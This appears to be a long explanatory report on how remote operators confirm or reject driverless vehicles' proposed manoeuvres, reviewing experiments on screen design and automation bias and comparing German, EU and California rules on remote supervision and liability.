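Among changes to the operator's screen, showing the reason for a suggestion has the best experimental support. In one US Army simulation, it raised the share of wrong suggestions that people caught from 46% to 81% without slowing them down. But the benefit disappeared in a second experiment with a fuller map, and other researchers found that explanations gave little protection when the machine was usually right.

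The evidence for other design choices is weaker. Researchers who build screens for remote operators have mostly measured speed, workload and ease of use, and a screen can do well on all three even if operators approve every proposal.

### Choosing a path, drawing one or giving a command

Choosing among several paths or drawing one requires more thought than approving a single plan, so either might reduce rubber-stamping.

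Colley and colleagues compared three ways for participants to guide simulated cars through roadworks. Participants chose from up to three paths that the software offered, clicked a series of points for the car to follow, or drew the path by dragging the mouse. In the table, only distance from the lane middle corrects for how far the cars had travelled.

| Method | Usability (out of 100) | Workload (20-point scale) | Distance from the lane middle |
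|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an offered path | 82 | 6.1 | 96 |
| Clicking points | 65 | 8.0 | 132 |
| Drawing the path | 58 | 9.7 | 130 |

Choosing was best on every measure and also left stopped cars waiting for the least time, partly because it required fewer inputs. At the starting zoom level, getting one car through the whole stretch took at least three choices, seven sets of points or ten drawings.

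A company that wants to move cars quickly should therefore offer operators paths to choose from. But Colley and colleagues didn't count how often participants picked a path that they should have refused. The lane measure also favours the offered paths over paths drawn with a mouse, because the offered paths appear to have followed the lanes.

In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml compared drawing a path and setting points with a simpler task, just labelling the obstacle. Eighteen people watched videos of six real driving situations and used a touch pen to resolve each one. Labelling the obstacle as "free", "static" or "dynamic" took 28 seconds on average, drawing a path took 34 and setting points took 36. With so few people, the differences in time could be due to chance. Labelling produced a significantly lower workload, but the experiment did not measure how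 often people chose the wrong label.

A wrong label could be worse than a badly drawn path, because the vehicle may stop treating the object as something to avoid. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that stops for a smoking manhole cover. The operator decides that the cover is harmless and moves the limit on how far ahead the car may plan. The car then plans a path through the cover. Vehicles are usually good at avoiding obstacles, but here the operator has overruled that protection.

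Their design therefore adds a second check. The car sends the new path to the operator and stays still until the operator approves it. The operator then watches the car drive and can stop it. In the demonstration, the operator changed the limit 26 seconds after the request, approved the path four seconds later and handed back control after another 17 seconds. The request took 47 seconds in total, more than twice the 20 seconds assumed in the earlier queue example. Four seconds may be enough for an operator who has just studied the scene. But because the path follows from the operator's own instruction, the operator may be inclined to think it looks right.

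Proposals can also be presented as commands for the operator to choose from. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a tablet screen with buttons such as "Bypass from Left" and tried it with 14 people who had operated vehicles remotely or helped to develop such systems. All but one thought that guiding a car this way was realistic, but four were reluctant to use the U-turn that the software suggested at a busy junction, since it wouldn't get the car into the traffic it needed to join. The sessions were unhurried and participants explained their thinking aloud, so it's unclear from them whether operators would be as critical at the end of a shift.

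When software lists commands or paths for an operator to choose from, it offers options that fit its own diagnosis of the problem. If it has mistaken a school bus that is loading children for a parked one, the list may consist of different ways to drive round it. Tener and Lanir include a tab that lists every command, and Winter and Nihalani allow for a notice that no option is good enough, but an operator has to suspect the diagnosis before either is useful.

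None of these four studies measured how often people approve a wrong plan. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025) describes earlier screens for remote assistance, and the results it reports for them are also usability and acceptance scores. The closest evidence on errors is still Layton's flight-planning experiment, whose results favoured sketching a route but came from too few pilots to be conclusive.

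### Showing the robot's reasons

When a robot displays only a suggestion, the operator has only that suggestion to check. If the robot also displays its reason, the operator can compare the reason with other evidence and may notice that it is false or out of date.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on this question, each with 60 people, mostly students. Participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town while watching for threats and answering messages. A software agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Messages from a commander contained the information participants needed to spot the wrong ones. The simulation paused while they decided.

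One group saw only the agent's suggestion, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw both plus how many hours old the agent's information was. The map showed risks on only the current route in the first experiment, and on both the current and suggested routes in the second. The table gives the average number of mistakes as a percentage. The last column is *d′*, the operator's sensitivity to errors, which is approximate because it is calculated from group averages.

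| Map and message | Wrong suggestions caught | Correct suggestions rejected | Decision time | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only: suggestion | 46% | 7% | 7.6 s | 1.4 |
| Current route only: suggestion and reason | 81% | 9% | 7.5 s | 2.2 |
| Current route only: suggestion, reason and age | 56% | 6% | 8.1 s | 1.7 |
| Both routes: suggestion | 83% | 31% | 10.9 s | 1.5 |
| Both routes: suggestion and reason | 85% | 32% | 12.5 s | 1.5 |
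| Both routes: suggestion, reason and age | 75% | 26% | 12.5 s | 1.3 |

With the simpler map, when people saw the agent's reason for a suggestion, they caught far more wrong suggestions, rejected only slightly more correct ones, and took no longer. The reason probably helped because they could compare it with what the commander had just told them.

Also showing how old the information was undid most of this gain. Wright and colleagues attribute the loss to ambiguity, since participants couldn't easily tell how a report's age affected its accuracy. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. Designers can at least conclude that each extra line of text needs a clear use.

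With the fuller map, even people who saw no reasons caught 83% of wrong suggestions, but they also refused about three in ten correct ones. Their *d′* was almost the same as that of people who used the simpler map, so the fuller map seems to have made them more suspicious without making them much better at telling good routes from bad. The catch rate alone would therefore overstate the map's benefit. The two maps were tested on separate groups in separate experiments, so some of the difference could come from the people.

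Remote operators rarely face six wrong suggestions in 18, so the percentages won't carry over, but the improvement in *d′* might carry over better. In the earlier model, with one proposal in 1,000 wrong and a miss 100 times as bad as a false rejection, raising *d′* from 1.4 to 2.2 would increase an ideal operator's catch rate from about 16% to about 52%. If *d′* grows with the square root of viewing time, operators would have to look at each proposal about 2.6 times as long to get the same improvement from looking longer alone.

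A fleet may not see so large a gain. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose vehicles for 120 simulated missions. Software recommended a vehicle each time, and its recommendations were correct 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. Some participants saw a medium amount of explanation, and the rest also saw how the software had calculated its scores.

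The fuller explanation made decisions faster and more accurate. With the less reliable software, people also rejected good advice less often. But the explanation didn't reduce the extra wrong advice people accepted when the software was more reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people who expect good advice may not look closely at the explanation. A robot whose plans are right 99.9% of the time would give operators even less reason to read it closely.

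Participants had up to 60 seconds to decide and learned after every mission whether the recommendation had been right. Remote operators usually have neither advantage, so explanations may help them less.

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept a proposal, even when it is wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, review two earlier experiments in which people who saw fuller explanations judged advice better overall, but mostly because they accepted more of the good advice, and they also became more inclined to agree. In another experiment, fuller explanations led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations and made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

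In their own experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions with software that was right 75% of the time, half with a brief explanation and half with a full one. With the full explanation, they decided faster and more accurately and found the work easier. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, also found that operators choosing between plans for several unmanned vehicles performed better when given more explanation, without taking longer or having a heavier workload.

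These experiments usually added several kinds of information at once. Tatasciore and colleagues' full explanation, for example, included both the reasoning and the predicted effect of conditions such as weather on each vehicle, so we can't tell which part helped. For a car, the predicted outcome would include the planned path, its speed, and where nearby people and vehicles are likely to go. Olson and Sarter's pilots often approved harmful actions because they couldn't tell what the automation would do, which is a good argument for displaying the predicted outcome even if operators never read the reasons.

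The evidence favours a short reason that the operator can check at once, such as "Stop arm appears folded" with the arm outlined in the video. A long list of the factors the software used would probably take too long to check.

### Showing the robot's confidence

Winter and Nihalani's patent application describes paths coloured by confidence. If confidence is lower when the robot is more likely to be wrong, the colours could show operators when to check more carefully.

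Tatasciore and colleagues tested simple confidence labels. For about half of their students, the software marked each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Overall, the labels didn't improve accuracy, speed or workload, or make the explanations more useful. The students did pay attention to the labels, rejecting more wrong recommendations when confidence was lower, but they also rejected more correct ones and took longer.

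In an experiment published by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter in 2006, pilots used a system that advised on ice forming on an aircraft. Pilots who could see the system's changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice, but many of them disagreed with the system whenever its confidence was low, even when it was right.

Both results suggest that people use a confidence label to decide whether to agree with a proposal, although its best use is in deciding how carefully to check. The label also adds little to a request for help, since low confidence is often why the robot asked. It can do harm if the software is wrong but reports high confidence, as it might with a bus it has misread.

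A company's software could use the robot's confidence score to give operators more time on low-confidence requests, or to send those requests to a second operator, while hiding the score so that operators judge the scene without knowing how sure the robot was. No published test appears to have compared this with showing the score.

### Answering before seeing the robot's plan

Operators could also record their own judgment of the scene before they see the robot's proposal. People tend to default to the first plan they see, so this order should make their judgment more independent.

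In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ways of presenting a simulated AI's suggestions, some of them wrong, to 199 people choosing healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. Still others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click to request it.

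People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the last three designs, which the researchers called cognitive forcing, than when they saw the suggestion and explanation straight away. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so it could vary a lot between operators.

Wright and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ratings and performance. With the simpler map, the group that saw both the suggestion and the reason caught the most errors but gave the agent the lowest usability scores. A company that chooses screens by operator preference could therefore reject the one that best helps operators catch errors. For the same reason, the high usability score for choosing offered paths may not mean that operators catch more errors that way.

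Making a judgment before seeing a proposal can make people more resistant to advice without making them more accurate. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. In a robot fleet, the same effect would mean that operators refuse more correct plans and more vehicles stand still. The study's task is closer to remote operation than choosing ingredients is, because it involved professionals judging images.

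A forced wait is easier to build but probably less useful. Waymo's cars get answers within seconds on average, so a 30-second delay would change the service completely. A shorter delay might only make operators look away until the button works. Becker and colleagues noted that a forced delay also failed to help people find rare targets.

Asking for a written reason would take even longer, and a menu of reasons could become one more thing to click. Skitka's students followed almost as many wrong instructions when told they must check, so there is reason to doubt any reminder that people can satisfy without looking. It might be better to require the operator to click on the part of the video that supports the answer, such as the folded stop arm. This would take a second or two, would be hard to do without finding the arm, and would leave a record of what the operator looked at. Nobody appears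 to have tested this on remote operators.

The added workload depends on how many requests the design covers. In the illustrative queue, an extra 10 seconds on every request would raise the 70 agents' utilisation from 48% to 71%, just past the level at which performance dropped in the missile simulation. Adding 10 seconds to only one request in 20 would raise utilisation by about one percentage point.

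Judge-first questions therefore suit a small set of serious requests, such as those about signals, school buses or people directing traffic. A company could also use them on a random sample of other requests to measure how often operators reach the robot's conclusion independently, which would help it estimate the catch rate.

### Wording the question and setting the default

No published experiment appears to have compared ways of wording the question a remote operator is asked, so arguments for any particular wording rest on reasoning and on research about other kinds of questions.

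Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with statements put to them. In surveys that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described in 1981, a majority agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and a majority of other respondents agreed with the reverse. Operators should be less prone to this habit when they can check the answer in the picture, but a blurred picture makes them more prone to it.

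The question in Austin was "is this a school bus with active signals?", and answering "No" released the car. A habit of agreeing would therefore have done no harm, but the question offered no protection against a quick glance that missed the lights, because an operator who didn't see them would naturally answer "No". This is a serious flaw in any question where an operator who sees nothing will give the answer that lets the robot proceed.

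An open question such as "What is the bus doing?" doesn't suggest an answer, so the operator has to look at the bus to reply. But typing takes time, and software would have to interpret the reply correctly before the car could use it.

A short list of observations might keep most of the benefit. The operator could select "red lights flashing", "stop arm out", "lights off and arm folded" or "can't tell". Only "lights off and arm folded" would release the car, and selecting it by accident is harder than failing to notice the lights and arm. The list also separates the state of the signals from the question of whether the vehicle is a school bus.

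The operator should also know what each answer will make the car do. It is hard to tell from the Austin wording whether a given answer will make the car pass the bus. Five of Tener and Lanir's participants wanted the "Progress Slowly" command refined, and one couldn't tell whether the car would creep forward and stop or cover a fixed distance. Since experienced people had this trouble with a button that names a movement, they may have more trouble with a question that doesn't mention one.

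The default matters when the operator does nothing or is unsure. In a 2003 online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out, and 42% when they had to opt in. Organ donation is a personal choice without a correct answer, so the experiment shows that defaults can strongly affect decisions, but not that they help operators catch errors. Le Large and colleagues' car is cautious by default and stands still until the operator approves its path. It also has to keep receiving the approval signal while it drives, which protects against a lost connection.

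Staying still is a good default when a car is beside a loading school bus, because the bus will soon leave and the car loses only a minute. In front of a fire station, staying still may be more dangerous than moving. Designers should therefore set the default for each type of request and place, and the screen should state what will happen if nobody answers.

It could also help to have operators press one button to report what they see, then another to let the car go. But they may soon start pressing both in one movement. Requiring the second button only for the few requests where an error could injure someone would make this habit form more slowly.

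### Evidence that the robot has not interpreted

An operator can catch the software's mistakes only by checking its conclusions against another source of information. In Wright and colleagues' experiments, that source was the commander's messages. For a remote operator, the most important source is the raw video.

Nick and colleagues asked participants to rate the relevance of each kind of information from 1 to 7. All 18 gave the front video a 7. The mirror views averaged 5, sensor information 2.4 and the map 1.7. The participants dealt mainly with obstacles, and the sensor information never contained an error, so they had no chance to learn when the other sources would be useful. But the ratings suggest that operators would not object to a screen that shows the video first and the three-dimensional picture later.

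If glare hides the stop arm from the main camera, a second camera at another angle may still show it. Six of Tener and Lanir's 14 participants wanted all-round views, particularly from the rear camera, and five wanted cameras they could control themselves.

Rewinding the video helps operators judge flashing signals. A flashing light is dark for part of each cycle, so an active signal can look off in a still picture or a brief glance. A few seconds of earlier video would show the flashes, and might also show a school bus's stop arm swinging out. Waymo's agents can already rewind, but they have to decide to do it. The screen could play the last few seconds automatically on requests about signals.

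Map data is useful because it doesn't depend on the weather or the camera. A map can show that a junction normally has a traffic light, that a school is nearby or that the road ahead is one-way. But maps go out of date, especially around construction, so if the map conflicts with the video, the operator should look more closely before deciding.

Showing operators the traffic signs that the car has already passed also gives them context. One participant in Tener and Lanir's study valued the display of traffic signs because an operator is "landing" in the scene "from nowhere". Every Waymo agent who opens a request is in the same position.

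Each additional view takes time and attention, as the side panel did in Colley and colleagues' study. That panel showed another vehicle, whereas a second view of the same scene would at least be relevant, but it could still distract from the main picture. Software could open the second camera only when the first is obscured, and the map only when it conflicts with the robot's plan.

No published experiment appears to have measured how many more errors remote operators catch with raw video than with the software's picture. A company could run one cheaply by showing operators the same recorded requests with each view. The recordings would need to include scenes the software got wrong, since the two views would otherwise match.

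### One request, redesigned

Suppose a car stops facing a bus on a wide street, and its software can't determine whether the bus is loading children. The agent receives the following kind of request instead of a yes/no question.

The screen opens on the front video, starting ten seconds before the car stopped and playing at double speed until it catches up. The agent answers the question "What do you see on the bus?" by choosing "red lights flashing", "stop arm out", "lights off and arm folded" or "can't tell", then clicks on the part of the picture that supports the answer. The car's own reading stays hidden until the agent has done both.

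If the agent reports flashing lights or a stop arm, or can't tell, the car stays put and the request ends. The car sends another request if the bus is still there after a minute. If the agent reports that the lights are off and the arm is folded, the screen shows the car's reading with a brief reason, such as "possible stop arm, left side", outlined on the video. Below that, it shows the planned path and the words "The car will pass the bus". The agent can then press "Go" or "Stay". If the car's reading conflicts with the agent's, the software sends the same request to a second agent, who doesn't see the first answer, and the car waits for both answers.

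| Change | What it should do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The video starts before the stop | Reveal flashing lights and a moving stop arm | Operators value the front video, but nobody has measured errors caught |
| Four observations replace yes and no | Stop a missed signal from counting as permission to go | Reasoning, with distant support from surveys |
| The agent clicks on the evidence | Make it hard to answer without looking | Reasoning only |
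| The car's reading appears after the answer | Keep the agent's first judgement independent | Laboratory experiments, though people may also reject more good advice |
| A short reason appears on the video | Help the agent notice a conflict | Strong in one of Wright and colleagues' experiments, absent in the other; weaker when the machine is usually right |
| The screen displays the path and its consequence | Show the agent what "Go" means | Indirect, from pilots who approved actions they couldn't foresee |
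| The car stays stopped unless released | Make silence and doubt safe | Follows from the design, at the price of some delay |
| A second agent judges conflicts | Prevent one wrong answer from releasing the car | Blinded second readings of mammograms caught more cancers |

In Austin, the stop arms were out and the lights were flashing, so the agent would have had several chances to notice. The design would still fail if the bus were so hard to see that both agents made the same mistake as the software and thought the arm was folded.

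The extra steps might add 15 seconds to a request. In the illustrative queue, using them for one request in 100 would raise the 70 agents' utilisation by less than half a percentage point, plus a little for the second opinions. Using them for every request would raise utilisation from 48% to 83%, and the pressure to hurry would probably undo much of the benefit.

A company shouldn't adopt all eight changes at once based on the table. Some could cancel out the benefits of others, as the age of the information did in Wright and colleagues' first experiment. The company could use recorded requests to compare the old screen with the new one, then remove one change at a time to see which matter. It should also count the correct plans that agents refused, because a screen that made them refuse every plan about buses would catch every error in those plans.

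## What do laws and standards require of the person who confirms?

German law comes closest to requiring a real check, because the person who approves a driverless vehicle's manoeuvre must assess it first and may release the vehicle only if the manoeuvre is safe. But the rules in Germany, the EU and the United States don't appear to set a minimum share of wrong proposals that this person must catch.

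### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021 Germany changed its road traffic law to let vehicles without a driver operate in approved areas. The law's explanatory memorandum gives shuttle buses and goods transport as examples (Library of Congress, 2021). A "technical supervisor" replaces the driver and can switch off the vehicle's autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres from a distance, but doesn't steer. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" among the law's principles. Germany didn't allow remote driving until 2025, through a separate ordinance.

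The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires the vehicle to manage its ordinary driving without constant monitoring. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", which means stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor, with enough data to decide on them. If the supervisor specifies a different manoeuvre, the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger people.

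Suppose a broken-down van blocks a lane beside a solid centre line. The automated vehicle stops, proposes crossing the line and waits for its supervisor to approve. As with May Mobility's requests, the approval relaxes a limit that otherwise applies. But the supervisor judges a manoeuvre, so they can tell more clearly what their approval will lead to than the agent in Austin could, who answered a question about a bus.

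The bill originally came close to making rubber-stamping a legal duty. It obliged the supervisor to release the vehicle as soon as the vehicle displayed a manoeuvre and the data allowed the situation to be judged. Read literally, this applied even if the supervisor found the manoeuvre dangerous. The parliamentary transport committee rewrote the clause (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur*, 2021). The supervisor must now "assess" the manoeuvre, and the duty to release the vehicle applies only if the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic safety. The data must also allow that particular supervisor to judge the situation, so a blurred picture is a legal ground for refusing.

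The revised text keeps the words "as soon as", so a supervisor who has assessed a manoeuvre as safe must release it promptly. This is reasonable, but the law doesn't specify how long the assessment should take.

### Who may supervise, and what they must record

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance last amended in May 2026, requires a supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, electrical or automotive engineering, training by the vehicle's manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. Anyone with more than three penalty points on their driving record cannot be a supervisor.

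Supervisors may delegate work to helpers with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The helpers must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. This test is the closest the ordinance comes to examining how well people check proposed plans, but handling a malfunction is a different skill from noticing that a plausible plan is wrong. The engineering degree has a similar weakness, since there is no evidence that engineers are better at spotting a folded stop arm.

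A stronger rule applies to each stop. Before ending a minimal-risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. That would be hard to do with a reflexive click, and in a large fleet it would take many agents. In the illustrative queue of 3,000 cars and 6,000 requests an hour, spending a minute on each request would keep 100 agents busy without a pause, when Waymo had about 70 on duty. The German rule would cover fewer requests, because it applies only when the vehicle has gone into the minimal-risk condition, whereas Waymo's cars often send requests while they keep driving.

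The rule has an exception for stopped vehicles that endanger traffic. Somebody must remove the vehicle from the road immediately, and the supervisor uses the stored data to investigate afterwards. The exception would probably cover cars stuck at dark crossings, as in San Francisco.

The vehicle must request a release with "sufficient" time to spare, but neither the statute nor the ordinance's rules on supervisors and their interface specify how many seconds that is. Those rules also don't limit the number of vehicles per supervisor or require a test with wrong proposals. They are stricter about availability. An applicant must prove that somebody can release manoeuvres at any time. The authority must withdraw the operating area's permit if that is no longer so, but a fleet would meet this condition even if its supervisors approved everything within two seconds.

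The law also requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, to store the number and times of released manoeuvres and the commands sent to the vehicle from outside. The federal motor transport authority may collect these data, along with the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications. But the law doesn't list refusals as a separate category, and nobody has to record whether a released manoeuvre was right. The authority could see that a supervisor released 40 manoeuvres in an hour, which might justify an inspection, but it couldn't calculate what share of wrong proposals the supervisor caught.

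There is little practical experience to judge these rules by. Companies had not introduced vehicles of this kind in significant numbers by May 2026, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026).

### What EU law adds

Manufacturers can also seek approval for the whole EU under Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles. It provides for a "remote intervention operator". When the vehicle is standing still, this operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, but the automated system remains in charge of driving. The vehicle must have cameras that let the operator assess the situation inside and around it. The regulation doesn't appear to set a response time, a staffing ratio or a standard of accuracy.

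As of May 2026, EU approval covered only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. In 2022 the Commission aimed to develop rules for larger series by July 2024.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in naming the psychological problem of automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

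However, Article 14 doesn't apply directly to driverless cars. The Act leaves motor vehicles and most drones to their own safety laws, and only requires the Commission to take Article 14 into account when it writes future rules under those laws. As adopted, the Act applies directly to AI that performs a safety function in machinery if the machine needs an outside conformity assessment. Some warehouse and delivery robots could therefore fall under Article 14 while robotaxis do not, even though a robotaxi's errors are more dangerous.

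The duty is also not yet in force for AI built into products. It was due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028.

Explaining automation bias to Skitka's students reduced their errors, but they still made many, so the experiments give only modest support for relying on awareness. A company could meet an awareness requirement with an hour of training and leave the screen, the queue and the wording of the questions unchanged. Article 14 would require more if regulators took "effectively" to mean that companies must show evidence that overseers catch errors, as Langer and colleagues suggest.

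One paragraph of the same article sets a more exact requirement for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border work. This is close to blinded double reading in mammography. No comparable rule covers an operator who confirms that a robot may pass a school bus.

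### California's rules and the industry's

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that open the state to driverless heavy trucks and expand oversight of all autonomous vehicles, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules allowing manufacturers to test and deploy heavy-duty autonomous* (2026). Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that the rules also include new standards for remote operations staff.

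The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that wants to run driverless vehicles to describe its remote operations in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The description must cover what triggers a request for assistance, how fast remote assistants respond, what data they see and how it helps them understand the situation, the average and maximum transmission delays, and the assistants' training.

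For transmission delays, the company must also describe how it tested that its operations can cope with them. The list contains no similar requirement for human error, so a company does not have to state how often an assistant mistakes a red light for a green one. The department could presumably ask for such figures anyway, because the safety case has to rest on relevant evidence.

The definitions also bear on Koopman's dispute with the companies over what counts as driving. California defines a remote assistant as someone who gives the vehicle information or advice so that it can continue a trip, and the role excludes remote driving. A remote driver performs "part or all" of the dynamic driving task in real time. The department lists recognising and classifying objects and events as part of that task, so an assistant who decides whether a bus's signals are active is arguably doing part of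 the driving. The department probably didn't intend this, since its examples of remote driving are braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear. But the wording gives Koopman a better argument than the companies' letters suggest.

The industry's standard, the 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, makes the same distinction between advice and driving. It is voluntary, but it has some force because an outside auditor assessed Waymo against it.

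Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and no statute seems to have set any by early December 2026. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare safety cases. If it followed California's model, manufacturers would describe the operator's check, but the law would not set a standard for it. The closest thing to a federal rule was the staffing condition in Zoox's exemption, which ran until August 2026.

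### Who answers for a wrong approval?

In Germany, the company running the vehicle is liable first. As the vehicle's keeper, it is liable for injury and damage from the vehicle's operation even without fault, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain. Only force majeure excuses the keeper, and a defect in the automation normally doesn't count as force majeure. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, so they don't have to prove whether the software or the supervisor was wrong.

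The supervisor is personally liable only for a culpable breach of the statutory duties, and ordinary carelessness counts as culpable. The law presumes that a human driver was at fault in a crash unless the driver proves otherwise, but it does not presume that a supervisor was. German labour courts also limit how much of a loss an employer can pass on to an employee who was only slightly careless.

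Proving that an operator was careless will be difficult, because even an ideal operator approves some wrong proposals when errors are rare. Giving the same recorded request to other trained operators would provide better evidence than the wrong approval alone. If most of them approve it too, the fault probably lies with the picture, the question or the time allowed, all of which the company controls.

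Manufacturers can be liable for defective products. A revised EU directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A screen that hides the evidence against a robot's proposal might count as a defect, although no court appears to have decided such a case.

In the United States, employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and a company such as Waymo is both the employer and the developer of the driving system. Traffic violations are treated similarly. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, so the agent in Michigan would not get the ticket for passing the bus in Austin. In California, a police officer who sees a car in autonomous mode commit a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

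These rules mostly protect remote operators from paying damages. They protect them less from dismissal, public blame or prosecution.

### The operator as a crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argued in 2019 that people who work beside automation often take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although it protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human instead of protecting the people inside. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

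A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is closer to remote supervision. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but the NTSB also criticised Uber for overseeing its safety drivers poorly and for lacking adequate means to counter the complacency that comes with watching a machine that usually works.

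Remote operators fit Elish's description in some respects better than Vasquez did. They have seconds to answer, and they see what the company's software shows them. The company decides how many cars they serve and how rare errors are among their requests. After the Austin incident, a trade headline blamed human error before investigators had determined any cause. But an operator who can easily refuse a proposal has more control than a pilot in a failing aircraft. The argument is strongest where refusing is hard, for example because the queue is long or the picture is poor.

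### Oversight as a reason to allow a system

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, such as those used in court decisions. Green found that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Green also found that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human in the loop instead of showing that the algorithm is good enough to use.

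In Germany, the technical supervisor of an autonomous vehicle may exist partly to make the vehicle lawful, whether or not the supervisor improves safety. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport describes technical supervision as "in line with" the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that traditionally required every moving vehicle to have a driver.

But the comparison has limits. Green wrote about decisions in which an algorithm's advice can determine a person's liberty or benefits, with no physical check on the result. German regulators also examine the vehicle itself, which must refuse dangerous manoeuvres, so their approval doesn't depend on the supervisor alone. Green's point applies more strongly to decisions that the vehicle hands over because it can't make them, such as how to interpret a signal.

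Green would keep oversight, but an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the policy assumes. The public could then review that case. For a robot fleet, this would mean measuring how well operators' confirmation works before a regulator counts it as a safeguard.

A defender of mandatory oversight can reply that requiring a named, trained person creates a record and a duty. Under the German rules, someone has to explain in writing why the vehicle stopped, and investigators know whom to ask. Releasing a manoeuvre without assessing it breaks the law, so an employee has a legal ground for resisting a manager who wants faster answers. If software alone released the vehicle, nobody would have that duty or that legal ground.

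This is a good reason to keep a person, but it doesn't answer Green's objection, because a record can exist even if the person caught nothing. A record also makes Elish's problem worse if it contains the operator's name and the time of the click but not the video, the length of the queue or the robot's recommendation. A fair record would include all of these, so that investigators could judge the company's choices as well as the operator's.

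### Rules for the check and rules for a person's presence

| Rule | What it requires of the check itself | What it otherwise requires |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic law and ordinance | Assess each manoeuvre, release it only if it is safe, document why the vehicle stopped | A qualified supervisor, available at any time |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Confirm a proposed manoeuvre only at standstill | Cameras showing the inside and surroundings |
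| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not yet in force for products; only indirect for cars) | A design that lets people override the system and stay aware of automation bias | Competent people with authority to intervene |
| California's 2026 safety case | No standard of accuracy | A description of response times, data, delays and training |
| Industry best practice of 2023 (voluntary) | Limit the operator's role to information or advice | Nothing enforceable |
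| Zoox's federal exemption (until August 2026) | Attentiveness | A trained assistant on duty |

Only the German rules govern how a person must decide on an individual proposal. Article 14 is the only provision that addresses why people decide badly. The German duty will mostly matter after something has gone wrong, when a court asks whether the supervisor assessed the manoeuvre. No authority has to check beforehand how well supervisors assess manoeuvres.

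The ordinance requires much more of the vehicle than of its supervisor. Tests must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than one driven by a person, and testers may deliberately cause faults in its equipment to see how the vehicle reacts. An authority could test supervisors in much the same way, by sending them recorded proposals that it knows are wrong.
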